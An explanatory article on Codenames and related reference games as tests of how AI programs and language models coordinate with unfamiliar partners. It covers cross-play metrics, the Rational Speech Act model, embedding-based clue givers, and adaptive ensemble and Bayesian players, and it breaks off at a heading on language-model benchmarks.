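# Word-association games as tests of how AI communicates with unfamiliar people

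## The games and the problem of an unfamiliar partner

In a word-association game, one player gives a short clue and a partner works out which words or pictures it stands for. The best known is Codenames, a board game by Vlaada Chvátil that came out in 2015. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology took it up because it lets them measure a familiar difficulty. A clue works only if the partner connects it with the same things as the player who gave it, but people differ in the connections they make, as do computer programs. Two strangers have to rely on little more than what most speakers of their language know, without the years of shared references that old friends have.

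An unfamiliar partner is one with whom a player has not trained, played or agreed on signals before. An AI system that talks with the public meets such partners all the time, and a word game is an easy way to test how well it communicates with them.

### Codenames and its variants

Two teams share a grid of 25 word cards. One player on each team, the clue giver (called the "spymaster" in the game), can see a key that assigns nine words to the starting team and eight to the other team, and marks seven as neutral "bystanders" and one as the "assassin". The guessers see only the words. On each turn, the clue giver says one word and the number of cards it refers to. For example, "Orbit: 2" might refer to MOON and SATELLITE. The clue cannot be a word still visible on the board.

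The guesser then picks cards one at a time and learns the category of each. After a correct pick, the guesser may pick again, up to a total of one more than the number in the clue. The extra pick allows the guesser to go back to a card missed on an earlier turn. Picking a bystander ends the turn. Picking the other team's card also ends the turn and brings that team closer to winning. Picking the assassin loses the game immediately. The first team to have all its cards revealed wins. Clues for a single word are fairly safe but slow. To go faster, a clue giver has to link two or three targets with one word while avoiding every other card. This means relying on looser links, which two people are most likely to disagree about.

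Most AI research on Codenames uses a one-team version, which Archibald and Brosnahan (2024), in *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game*, trace back to the first AI paper on the game, in 2019. The board stays the same, but only one team gives clues and turns over cards. It wins by finding all its words and loses by hitting the assassin or uncovering all of the absent opponent's cards. Researchers usually report the win rate and the "win time", which is the average number of turns in the games that the pair won. Archibald and Brosnahan point out that these scores often fail to rank pairs, because one pair may win slightly less often than another but in fewer turns.

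Removing the opponent also changes what counts as a good clue. In *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024), language models played both versions. Cautious play mostly did well with one team, while risky play tended to win more often against a cautious opposing team. The one-team version is the cleaner test of communication because players never have to gamble to beat an opponent who is about to finish.

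Codenames Duet, from 2017, was designed as a cooperative game. Two players sit on opposite sides of the same 25 words, and each sees a different key with nine goal words, three assassins and 13 neutral words. They take turns as clue giver and guesser. The keys overlap, so there are 15 goal words in all, and the pair has nine turns to find them in the standard game. *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* (Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues, 2023) adapted the game by having clue givers write down which words they meant and why, without showing their partner. An ordinary record of a game contains only the clues and guesses, so researchers can't use it to tell a misunderstanding from a lucky hit.

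### Picture reference games

Psychologists have long used a related design, the reference game, which *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews. A "director" and a "matcher" look at the same set of pictures, often abstract figures with no ready name. The director describes one of them and the matcher picks it out. In a repeated reference game, the same partners see the same figures round after round, so an experimenter can watch how the description of a figure changes as they build up a history. Between people, it typically shrinks to a word or two. The director is a clue giver and the matcher a guesser, as in Codenames, but the game exercises different skills. A director may use as many words as needed, and in the usual form both players see the intended figure and the matcher's choice after each trial. In Codenames, a word leaves play once the guesser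 has found it, so a pair seldom has reason to name the same thing twice within a game. Codenames therefore depends mostly on predicting how a partner will interpret a new clue, while repeated reference games depend mostly on what the partners do with earlier descriptions.

### Self-play and cross-play

A program's score depends heavily on its partner. Self-play is play between copies of the same agent, and cross-play is play between agents built or trained separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show why scores in the two can differ. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they choose the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent that trains by playing with itself settles on one of the nine and earns the full point every time. When it meets another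 agent trained separately in the same way, the chance that both settled on the same lever is one in nine, so the expected score is about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so two players who both plan for a stranger would pull it and earn 0.9, but a method that only maximises the self-play score would never choose it.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formulas. Let J(x, y) be the expected score when x plays the first role and y the second, and let A and B be two separately trained pairs, with members A₁ and A₂, B₁ and B₂. Then

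SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

XP(A, B) = ½ · [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. A small gap means agents do about as well with new partners as with their training partners, and a large one means they depend on arbitrary habits from training.

It is an open question how different two agents must be before pairing them counts as a test with a stranger. Researchers commonly train one program several times from different random starting points and pair the results. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this makes the test too easy. They wrote 22 variants of the same training program, ran each eight times, and kept the 11 variants that played competently. Pairings within a variant scored 4.89 and pairings across variants scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error, so the common practice seems adequate for this one algorithm in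 the cooperative game Yokai. The result is less reassuring for word games. Eight runs of a program that all consult the same table of word associations might differ in their habits of play but would still connect "river" with the same words, so cross-play in a word game needs partners whose associations differ.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish zero-shot coordination, in which the players get no chance to adjust to each other, from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent learns about its partner while they play. A Codenames game with a stranger involves both, since the first clue is zero-shot and, from the second clue on, the players can learn from earlier play. A more important difference from the lever game is that words carry a lot of shared background. The levers have no names, and Hu and colleagues deliberately left out the kind of background that lets two people who have lost each other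 in New York think of the same meeting place. Two strangers who speak English agree about most of the background to words before they start, and the difficulty comes from the parts they don't agree on.

### Common ground, convention and repair

Common ground is the knowledge that partners share and know they share. It includes what any two members of a community can assume they both know and what a particular pair has experienced together.

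A convention between two partners, which psychologists also call a conceptual pact, is a way of referring to something that they have settled on through their shared history. A community convention is shared by a whole population. For example, Hawkins and colleagues note that a customer can order an "espresso" in any American café and expect roughly the same drink. Both kinds are arbitrary to a degree, since another word would have served, and both last because people expect one another to keep to them. People can even keep to a pact after they no longer need it. Hawkins and colleagues recount an experiment from 1996 in which people called a picture "the shoe" until other shoes appeared beside it, switched to "the pennyloafer", and in many cases went on saying "the pennyloafer" after the other shoes had gone.

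Repair means finding and fixing a misunderstanding. In conversation, it includes asking what the other person meant, asking for confirmation, and correcting oneself unprompted. The rules of Codenames forbid nearly all of this. The clue giver may say only the clue, so partners can repair a misunderstanding only through the next clue or guess. In Duet, if the guesser picks a goal word that the clue giver did not have in mind, the clue giver must also act as though they had intended it, so a pair can score a point through a misunderstanding.

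### Different associations and different rules

A clue may fail for either of two reasons, which Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024), in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, separate using the linguists' terms semantics and pragmatics. In Codenames, semantics is how strongly a particular player, whether a person or a program, associates one word with another. Many programs take these associations from a word embedding, a list of numbers for each word, set so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Two programs that use different embeddings, such as the common word2vec and GloVe, can disagree about which card is closest to a clue even if they play by identical rules.

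Shaikh and colleagues illustrate the same thing between people. A clue giver says "slip" to mean FALL and DROP. The guesser thinks of a slip of paper, which is also a correct reading, and picks RECEIPT and CHECK.

Pragmatics is the rule a player uses to turn associations into a move. Bills and colleagues give the example of two guessers who use the same embedding. One always guesses as many cards as the number in the clue, in order of closeness. The other stops when no remaining card is within a fixed distance of the clue. If a clue giver expects the first guesser but gets the second, the guesser will stop before choosing all the cards a good clue was meant to cover. Players may also differ in how much they reason about each other. One guesser might skip a close card after working out from earlier clues that it cannot belong to the team, while a simpler guesser always takes the closest card.

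A guesser who stops after one card when the clue was for two may have missed the second link, or may have seen it and thought it too weak to risk. These causes can look the same to an observer, but the first guesser needs a different clue word, while the second might only need a safer one. Researchers who count only wins cannot tell what went wrong.

### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act model, RSA for short, is the standard mathematical account of how speakers and listeners reason about one another. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build it up in layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, who goes by the meaning of the words and does not think about the speaker at all. In the original version an utterance is either true or false of an object. A clue such as "river" is not true or false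 of BANK, but it fits to some degree, and the mathematics works just as well with degrees. Write a(c, t) for the strength of association between a clue c and a card t. The literal listener picks cards in proportion to it:

L₀(t | c) = a(c, t) / Σ a(c, t′), where the sum runs over all cards t′ still on the board.

The speaker imagines this listener and favours clues that make the listener likely to choose the target:

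S₁(c | t) ∝ exp{α · [log L₀(t | c) − cost(c)]}

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so one gets probabilities by dividing by the total over all clues the speaker could give. The cost term penalises long or awkward utterances. Every Codenames clue is one word, so it is natural to set the cost to zero, which reduces the formula to L₀(t | c) raised to the power α. The number α sets how strongly the speaker favours the best clue. A speaker choosing between two clues that would succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.45 gives the better one 57 per cent of the time with α = 1 and about 81 per cent with α = 5. This share approaches 100 per cent as α grows.

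One layer further up, a pragmatic listener imagines that speaker and works backwards from the clue, where P(t) is how likely each target was to begin with:

L₁(t | c) ∝ P(t) · S₁(c | t)

Scontras and colleagues work this through with three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use one word. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of one half. A speaker who means the circle can say "circle", which leaves no doubt, so with α = 1 she says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time and "square" half the time, because each word leaves the listener with two candidates. The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore compares one half with one third and gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4.

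These layers make it possible to isolate a mismatch in pragmatics. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) simulated speakers describing coloured shapes to a listener. One speaker planned for a literal listener. The other planned for a listener who reasons about speakers, and used fewer words (1.09 on average against 1.24, with four wrong pictures in view). With the terser speaker, a literal listener found the right picture 80.5 per cent of the time and a reasoning listener 81.2 per cent. With the wordier speaker, both reached about 85.5 per cent. Matching the listener's reasoning to the terser speaker's therefore gained only 0.7 percentage points, even though the researchers had chosen a set-up that made differences between speakers as large as possible. Slightly longer descriptions gained between four and five points,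 because the listener had learned the words imperfectly and the extra words compensated for its errors. The simulation has a tiny vocabulary, but it suggests that being more explicit can help with a partner whose semantics and pragmatics are both uncertain, an option that Codenames mostly removes.

*Comparing Models of Associative Meaning* (Shen, Hofer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people play word games in the way RSA describes, using a simplified Codenames and 1,460 people over four experiments. Clue givers chose an adjective for two target nouns, and guessers chose the two nouns that an adjective pointed to. The models scored a clue for a pair of targets by multiplying the two association strengths, so a clue with one strong and one weak link scored low. The last experiment used boards on which literal and recursive models disagreed most. The literal model's top-ranked answer matched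 the most common human answer on 74 per cent of the guessers' items, against 55 per cent for the best recursive model. For clue givers the figures were 65 and 50 per cent, with chance at 33 per cent.

That is clear evidence against RSA as a description of quick, one-off association play. However, the participants never played with a live partner, they spent 20 to 30 seconds on each item, and the method of choosing boards favoured cases in which recursive reasoning magnifies tiny differences in association that a person might well not notice. RSA remains useful for describing what a clue giver would do to be understood by a known listener, but with a stranger, L₀ is not known.

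### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The target is BANK, and the board also has BOAT and MONEY. The clue giver chooses between "river" and "loan", and the guesser is a literal listener of one of two types. "River" makes type A think of riverbanks and type B think mostly of boats.

| Clue and type of guesser | BANK | BOAT | MONEY | Chance of choosing BANK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
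| "river", type A | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| "river", type B | 4 | 14 | 2 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| "loan", either type | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9/20 = 0.45 |

The middle columns show association strengths, and the last column is calculated with the formula for L₀. If the clue giver knew the guesser was type A, "river" would be the better clue. If the guesser is a stranger who is equally likely to be either type, "river" succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40. "Loan" succeeds with probability 0.45 for either type, so it is the better clue for a stranger.

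Now suppose that the same guesser has already made one guess on an earlier turn, and that a type A guesser was three times as likely to make it as a type B guesser. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells the clue giver what to do with this. Bills and colleagues write it, for a partner type m and an observed action a, as

P(m | a) ∝ P(a | m) · P(m)

Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and the probability of type A rises from 0.50 to 0.75. "River" now succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50, which makes it a better clue than "loan". It is the better choice whenever the probability of type A is above 0.625. The only change is in the partner model, the clue giver's estimate of how this particular partner will read clues. The board and the clue giver's own associations are the same.

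Hawkins and colleagues instead have the speaker average the logarithm of the success probability over the partner's possible meanings, which heavily penalizes a clue that is very unlikely to succeed under any one of them. Under that rule, "river" needs a probability of about 0.74 to beat "loan", so 0.75 is barely enough. How cautious a clue giver should be with a stranger depends partly on which average is used.

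A very short test can make learning about a partner look pointless. In this example, "loan" works equally well with both types, so whether the guess is correct doesn't help identify the guesser's type. "River" is more informative, because a guess of BANK is three times as likely from type A. A clue giver who expects more choices of this kind might therefore open with "river", even though it is a worse first clue, and then adapt. With two choices in all, this yields 0.87 correct guesses on average, against 0.90 for saying "loan" twice. But with four, it yields about 1.82, against 1.80 for saying "loan" every time.

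Real partners are not limited to two known types. If the guesser fits neither, the rule will settle on whichever type is closer. Bills and colleagues guard against the worst of this by giving every action at least a small probability under every type. Otherwise, one odd guess could rule out all the types and leave nothing to update.

### Questions for the evidence

Clues that get shorter over a session may mean that the partners have formed their own conventions, or only that the player has got better at giving clues. If the shorthand depends on the partners' shared history, it should work less well with a newcomer, and a clue giver who understands this should go back to fuller descriptions when the partner changes.

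A player that has a partner model and uses it shows a narrow, practical form of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what another agent knows, believes or intends. In the BANK example, a good player says "loan" to a stranger and "river" to someone whose earlier guesses were like type A's. A player with fixed associations gives both the same clue, and may still score very well in self-play, where its partner has the same associations.

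The pair may also need to recover from a misunderstanding. Archibald and Brosnahan describe earlier Codenames programs that kept no record of past turns. After a wrong guess, such a program could repeat the same clue because it was still the best one by the program's own associations. Even players who do learn can end up further apart in how they use a clue. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the two players learn different things from an error. The guesser learns what the clue was supposed to mean and moves towards the clue giver's usage, while the clue giver learns how the guesser understood it and moves towards the guesser's. If both adapt fully, they can swap usages and fail again on the next round.

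## Simulations that pair programs with different word associations

Since 2019, researchers have tested Codenames players by pairing programs with each other, which lets them run thousands of games. They can also change one program's word associations while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible with human players. Any drop in the score must then come from the mismatch between the two programs' associations.

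### How an embedding player works

Most of these programs treat association as distance in a word embedding. The usual measure is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two words' lists of numbers, u and v, read as arrows in space:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. A simple guesser needs only the distance from the clue to every card still in play. It picks cards in order from the nearest, up to the number in the clue.

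The clue giver has to search. In the design that Kim, Ruzmaykin and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation and Codenames*, introduced, the program goes through the 10,000 most common English words and every combination of its remaining targets. A word c qualifies as a clue for a set of targets I only if

max d(c, w) over the targets w in I < min d(c, x) over all the cards x that the guesser should avoid

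Every target must be closer to the clue than any wrong card, and within a fixed threshold distance that sets how much risk the program takes. Kim and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With cautious thresholds, games took seven or eight turns, or roughly one card per turn, while programs with looser thresholds won faster but less often.

This rule in effect simulates the guesser. A partner with the same embedding ranks the cards in the same order, with every target ahead of every wrong card, so it cannot make a mistake. Perfect self-play is therefore mathematically guaranteed and does not show whether anyone else would understand the clues.

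With another partner, small differences in word associations can make a program lose. In an invented example, the clue is "space: 2" and the targets are MOON and ROCKET.

| Card | Distance for the clue giver | Distance for the guesser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MOON (target) | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| ROCKET (target) | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| STAR (assassin) | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Both programs rate all three cards as close to "space" and MOON as the closest. But the guesser's second pick is STAR, which ends the game. The clue passed the test by 0.02, which the rule treats the same as passing by 0.3.

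### What happens when the embeddings differ

Kim and colleagues ran a tournament on 30 boards, pairing every clue giver with every guesser. The clue givers used word2vec, GloVe in four sizes (50, 100, 200 or 300 numbers per word), or a combination of the two that joined each word's lists of numbers end to end. The guessers used the same embeddings or WordNet, a hand-built network that links words by relations such as "a poodle is a kind of dog". Pairs with identical embeddings won every game, and pairs with different embeddings won more than 80 per cent of games on average. When the guesser used WordNet, the embedding clue givers won between 3 and 37 per cent of games. Kim and colleagues did not use WordNet as a clue giver because it was slow and they could make little sense of its clues.

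Bills and colleagues later cited this tournament as showing that play is typically very poor when embeddings differ. That is fair for WordNet, which is not an embedding, but too strong for the rest. A much larger tournament by Archibald and Brosnahan shows the range of results better. Their clue giver had no threshold and always tried to cover as many cards as it could. With word2vec on both sides, it won practically every game, in 3.9 turns on average. When the guesser used the smallest GloVe embedding instead, the win rate fell to 62 per cent and wins took 7.5 turns on average. Pairs of GloVe embeddings of different sizes won between 80 and 95 per cent of their games, so even closely related embeddings differed enough to cause some losses.

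One remedy is to find a single embedding that works well with many partners. In the 2019 tournament, the clue giver that combined word2vec with the largest GloVe embedding won at least 90 per cent of its games with every embedding guesser. Its clues had to be close to their targets in both embeddings, which presumably weeds out associations found in only one. But this player still treats every partner alike, and Kim and colleagues suggested that a better one would take its partner's responses into account.

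A pair that shares an embedding can still play badly if the clue giver makes poor use of it. In *Competitive Language Games as Creative Tasks with Well-Defined Goals*, Spendlove and Ventura built a clue giver that averages the positions of its targets, subtracts those of the cards to avoid, and looks for a word in the resulting direction. It never checks how the guesser would rank the cards. They combined three clue givers with two guessers, using word2vec or GPT-2, an early language model, and played 30 two-team games for each match-up. The pair with word2vec on both sides did best, but it won only about a third of its games against a dummy opponent that uncovered one correct card every turn. The pair with GPT-2's embedding on both sides won no more often than it lost against a team that guessed at random.

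It is also hard to train a program to give clues by trial and error. Siu (2022), in *Towards Automating Codenames Spymasters with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each, deducting a point for every turn and 25 for the assassin. All four scored close to the random-choice average of −32, whereas a simple one-card-at-a-time rule averaged −10.4. The algorithms did learn on a board of four cards, so they probably failed on a full board because it has too many possible moves. The methods below keep the distance calculation and add some way of allowing for the partner.

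### The deductive hierarchy

In 2023, Bills and Archibald proposed a hierarchy of players who reason about each other, which Bills and colleagues describe in their later study. The hierarchy resembles the layers of the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, but its guessers use strict deduction instead of probabilities.

The simple guesser, at level 0, considers only the current clue and the cards in play. The level 0 clue giver works out how this guesser would respond to each possible clue and picks the one that uncovers the most team cards. The level 1 guesser assumes that its clues come from a level 0 clue giver. It lists all the ways the key could assign the cards and rules out those that would have led that clue giver to give a different clue. The level 1 clue giver plans for the level 1 guesser, and higher levels follow the same pattern.

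In an invented example, the opening clue is "ocean: 2" and the nearest cards are WHALE, SHIP and WAVE, in that order. A level 0 guesser picks WHALE and SHIP and keeps no record of the clue. A level 1 guesser picks the same two but also infers that WAVE is not a target, because a clue giver who always covers as many targets as possible would otherwise have said "ocean: 3". On the next turn, a level 1 clue giver can say "surf: 1" for BEACH, even if WAVE is closer to "surf", because the guesser will skip WAVE. A guesser that can deduce that a card is a target can use the extra guess to pick it. Higher-level pairs win in fewer turns because they get more information from each clue.

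But the deduction can fail if the assumption about the partner is wrong. If a level 1 clue giver says "surf: 1" to a level 0 guesser, the guesser picks WAVE. A level 1 guesser can also make the opposite error. If a cautious clue giver limited a clue to two cards because WAVE, a third target, seemed too weakly linked, the guesser wrongly rules out WAVE and skips it even when a later clue clearly fits it. In Bills and Archibald's simplified abstraction of Codenames, players who were not on adjacent levels did poorly together.

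The hierarchy also assumes that both players measure the same distances between words. If WAVE is far from "ocean" in the clue giver's embedding, the number 2 carries no information about WAVE. The guesser cannot represent degrees of doubt, because it treats each arrangement of the cards as either possible or impossible. When it turns over a card whose category it had ruled out, it can only discard its conclusions and start again.

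### The Adaptive Codenames Ensemble

Archibald and Brosnahan's player, the Adaptive Codenames Ensemble (ACE), contains several complete Codenames players, called experts, each with its own embedding. It tries out the experts with its partner and learns from the results which one to use, without reasoning about the partner's mind.

Earlier programs could repeat a clue that had just failed, which can be reasonable because the card the guesser wrongly picked can't be picked again. The more serious problem is that a program with the wrong embedding for its partner will keep choosing unsuitable clues in every game they play.

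ACE treats the choice of expert as a bandit problem, the standard model of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between finding out about the machines and using the one that has paid best so far. On each turn, ACE uses the expert with the highest upper confidence bound:

UCBᵢ = rᵢ + c · √(log N / nᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the average rating of the turns on which ACE used expert i, nᵢ is the number of those turns, N is the number of turns so far and c is a constant, which Archibald and Brosnahan set to 0.5. The second term is a bonus for experts that ACE has used only a few times. Say one expert has averaged 1.0 over ten turns and another has averaged 0.8 over two. Their scores are about 1.25 and 1.36, so ACE uses the second expert next despite its lower average. If it does badly, its average falls and its bonus shrinks.

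ACE needs a rating for every turn because a win or loss comes only at the end of a game, and several experts may have contributed to it. Archibald and Brosnahan therefore devised the Codenames Linear Team rating, or CoLT, which assigns a weight to each of the 36 ways a turn can end. In 32 of these, the guesser finds one to eight team cards and then either stops or hits a bystander, an opponent's card or the assassin. In three more, the first guess is a mistake, and in the last, the guesser finds all nine team cards.

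| Outcome of the turn | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Three team cards, no mistake | 2.27 |
| Two team cards, no mistake | 1.94 |
| One team card, no mistake | 1.71 |
| One team card, then a bystander | 0.01 |
| Opponent's card on the first guess | −4.70 |
| Assassin on the first guess | −9.74 |

A team's rating is the average weight of its turns. Archibald and Brosnahan fitted the weights so that the difference between two teams' ratings predicts which would win a two-team game. A team rated 1 point higher would win about 73 per cent of the time. The weights favour caution. A second card adds 0.24 to the weight of a safe one-card turn, while hitting a bystander instead subtracts 1.70. If the first card is certain and the only danger is a bystander, trying for the second raises the expected weight only when the risk is below about 12 per cent.

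CoLT was trained on 18,000 match-ups between made-up teams with randomly generated results, and some of its weights are odd. Finding all nine cards at once is the best turn possible, but its weight is only 1.53 because it was too rare in the data to be weighted accurately. CoLT can still rank two pairs when one wins more often and the other wins faster. For example, a rating of 0.86 corresponds on average to winning 94 per cent of games in 11.75 turns or 80 per cent in 6.25.

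Archibald and Brosnahan gave ACE seven experts and had it play series of 50 games with one partner at a time. They compared it with the expert that did best on average across all the partners, a choice that requires knowing the partners in advance. When one of the experts had the same embedding as the partner, ACE won 99 per cent of its games in either role, against 87 per cent for the best average expert. It also found the right expert quickly, making about two thirds of its rating improvement for the series in the first two games.

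Removing the matching expert makes the test more realistic for strangers. As a clue giver, ACE then won 88 per cent of its games, against 85 for the best average expert and 82 for choosing experts at random. As a guesser, it won 87 per cent, the same as the best average expert, but its CoLT rating was slightly lower (0.76 against 0.80). It also learned more slowly. As a clue giver, it needed ten games, or about 50 clues at around five turns a game, to make half of its improvement. That is a long time for a person to put up with poor clues, and someone who plays only once would not benefit from the learning.

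These averages also combine results from easy and hard unfamiliar partners. With a guesser that used the smallest GloVe embedding, ACE still had three other GloVe experts and won 94 per cent of games. With a word2vec guesser, it won only 76 per cent, and the best of its remaining experts would have won only 78 per cent. ACE can only choose among the experts it already has. It also does not identify why a clue failed. A bad result lowers the responsible expert's average, but the experts have no memory, so ACE may well repeat the clue if it picks the same expert again.

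### The Bayesian clue giver

Bills and colleagues combined several possible embeddings with explicit reasoning about the partner. Their clue giver starts with a set of partner types, each defined in principle by an embedding and a level in the deductive hierarchy. In the experiments, the types differed only in which of four embeddings they used: word2vec, the largest GloVe, ConceptNet Numberbatch (which adds links from a database of general knowledge) or dict2vec (which draws on dictionary definitions). The study therefore tested how the clue giver handles uncertainty about a partner's associations much more than uncertainty about the partner's strategy.

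The clue giver begins by treating all four types of guesser as equally likely. To evaluate a clue, it predicts how each type would respond in ten trials, each time shifting the clue's position in the embedding by a small random amount. This noise represents ways a real partner may differ from all four types. A clue like "space: 2" in the example above would fail in many of the ten trials, because a small shift is enough to put STAR ahead of ROCKET. A clue with a wide margin would succeed in nearly all of them.

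Each trial earns 1 point for every team card, 0 for a bystander and loses 1 for an opponent's card. Picking the assassin subtracts as many points as the team has cards, and taking the turn subtracts 1 point. The clue giver averages these scores, giving more weight to the types it considers more likely, and chooses the clue with the highest average.

Once the partner has guessed, the clue giver updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Bills and colleagues estimate how likely each type was to make that guess by counting how many of the type's ten trials produced it and adding one. If type A produced the guess seven times and type B never did, the odds shift by a factor of eight towards A. Adding one keeps every type possible, but it also limits how much the clue giver can learn from a single turn. If all ten trials for one type produced the guess and none for the other three types did, that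 type's probability rises from 25 per cent to 79 per cent (11/14), and a second such turn raises it to 98 per cent. In the most favourable case, two turns are therefore enough to identify the partner, whereas ACE took two games to get most of the way.

Each pair played 500 one-team games, enough to estimate its win rate to within three or four percentage points. Half of the test guessers used the four embeddings in the clue giver's set, and the other half used embeddings outside it: a smaller GloVe, word2vec joined to GloVe, fastText (which builds words from fragments of spelling) and ELMo (which comes from a language model). The table gives win rates in per cent when the clue reached the guesser without added noise.

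| Guesser's embedding | Best fixed clue giver | Bayesian, assuming no noise | Bayesian, assuming noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the set, average | 92.6 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Outside the set, average | 71.8 | 76.1 | 87.2 |
| GloVe, 100 numbers | 82.8 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| word2vec with GloVe | 89.4 | 95.6 | 99.0 |
| fastText | 61.0 | 65.6 | 80.2 |
| ELMo | 53.8 | 59.2 | 72.0 |

The clue giver that assumed noise did 6.6 points worse than the best fixed clue giver when the partner's embedding was in its set, and 15.4 points better when it was not. The loss is expected, because a partner that exactly matches one of the types will read even a clue with a tiny margin correctly, so avoiding such clues doesn't help. Assuming noise probably also makes it harder for the clue giver to tell the four types apart.

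The figures for the "best fixed clue giver" must come from choosing the best clue giver separately for each partner, because they include a perfect record with three of the four guessers inside the set, which no single embedding could achieve. A real player facing a stranger cannot make that choice, so the comparison is harder on the Bayesian player than it looks. With partners from outside the set, the noise-assuming clue giver beat even this baseline.

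Two of the outside embeddings are fairly familiar, since the set already includes some form of GloVe and word2vec. The results with fastText and ELMo are better evidence of how the clue givers do with unfamiliar partners. With those two, the noise-assuming clue giver won an average of 76 per cent of games, against 57 per cent for the best fixed one. Its advantage was therefore largest with the least familiar partners.

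It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from learning about the partner. With outside partners, the Bayesian clue giver without noise gained only 4.3 points over the best fixed clue giver, even though it also updates its beliefs. Noise added another 11.1 points. Some of that may come from better learning, because noise keeps the program from settling on the wrong partner type too quickly. But much of it could come from safer clues, which would help with any stranger from the first turn.

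The scoring rule also complicates the comparison. With a dict2vec guesser, the Bayesian clue giver without noise won 85.8 per cent of its games, while the fixed clue giver with the same embedding as the guesser won 70.2 per cent. Bills and colleagues attribute this to the assassin. When no good clue is available, the Bayesian player can choose one that risks a bystander, whereas the fixed player treats all wrong cards alike. Among partners inside the set, the dict2vec guesser accounts for the noise-free Bayesian player's whole advantage. Separating these effects would require a clue giver that uses the same scoring and noise but never updates its beliefs, which the study did not include.

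Bills and colleagues also ran the games with random noise added to every clue before it reached the guesser, which left little to learn from the guesser's mistakes. No clue giver did well, though the noise-assuming one was again the best on average. It won 45 per cent of games inside the set and 62.5 per cent outside, against 37 and 46.8 per cent for the best fixed clue giver.

### Why guessers learn less than clue givers

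The Bayesian guessers did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Bills and colleagues tested six versions. Without added noise, the versions' average win rates with clue givers from outside the set ranged from 41 to 53 per cent, while the best fixed guesser for each partner won 71 per cent.

The guesser learns less about its partner from each turn than the clue giver does, because only the clue giver knows the key. When the guesser picks BOAT in response to "river", the clue giver only has to infer what kind of guesser would do that. A guesser who hears "river" has to infer both the partner's associations and the cards the partner is trying to indicate. A surprising clue might come from an unusual embedding, or from an ordinary embedding and an awkward set of targets. The guesser therefore has to weigh every partner type against a large sample of possible keys, and many combinations explain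 the same clue about equally well.

Among the six versions, the guesser that committed fastest did best on average when clues had no added noise. It assumed no noise and used something close to the hierarchy's strict deduction, with the embedding of whichever clue giver currently seemed most likely. It won 97.5 per cent of games with partners inside the set, more than the best fixed guessers, but 53 per cent with partners outside it, 17 points below the baseline. The baseline had the benefit of hindsight, but a gap that large suggests that a guesser can do much worse by confidently settling on the wrong model of its partner.

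ACE shows the same imbalance between the roles. Without a matching expert, it beat the best average expert as a clue giver but not as a guesser, even though it never tries to infer anything about the key. Results from two quite different methods thus suggest that if only one member of a pair can adapt to the other, it should be the clue giver.

### Embeddings as stand-ins for people

Some researchers have tested embedding-based clues on people, but Bills and colleagues tested their adaptive players only with other programs, as did Archibald and Brosnahan, who argue that ACE adapts fast enough to be useful with human partners. That is plausible only if one of ACE's experts resembles the person about as closely as a matching embedding resembles a program. A person is by definition outside the set of experts, and with partners outside that set, progress was slower and the results depended on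 having an expert similar to the partner.

The noise in the Bayesian model also poorly represents how people differ. The program draws new noise for each trial, so an unusual reading of one clue doesn't help predict the next, except through the four types. But a person's unusual associations tend to be related. A sailor who connects "bow" with SHIP rather than ARROW will probably also read "deck" and "sheet" in a nautical sense. A human partner could notice this after one or two clues, while ACE and the Bayesian clue giver could use it only if one of their embeddings happened to favor sailing meanings.

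Simulated partners also differ from people in vocabulary. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* lists a limited vocabulary among the weaknesses of embedding players. Archibald and Brosnahan's programs all used the same 10,575 words, so any clue one program could give was also in its partner's embedding. A person may not know the clue word at all, or may know it from a film or a joke that rarely comes up in the text used to train the embedding.

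Finally, the partners behind these win rates never change. Apart from any noise that the experimenters add, they give the same response to the same clue on the same board in the fiftieth game as in the first. This makes them easier to learn about, but it also prevents the pair from developing shared usages. With a person, both players may adapt at once and each end up with the other's usage. Neither set of experiments was designed to reveal this problem.

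## Language models as players in word-game benchmarks

A large language model can play a word game from a written description of the rules and the board. It has a far bigger vocabulary than an embedding player, and it can use names, jokes and stories as well as statistical closeness between words. Other language models may also be more familiar partners for it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and could share many associations.

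Several benchmarks have tested how well language models play together. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones now exist, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models play. The comparisons between partners and between tasks are more informative.

### Mixed pairs in Codenames

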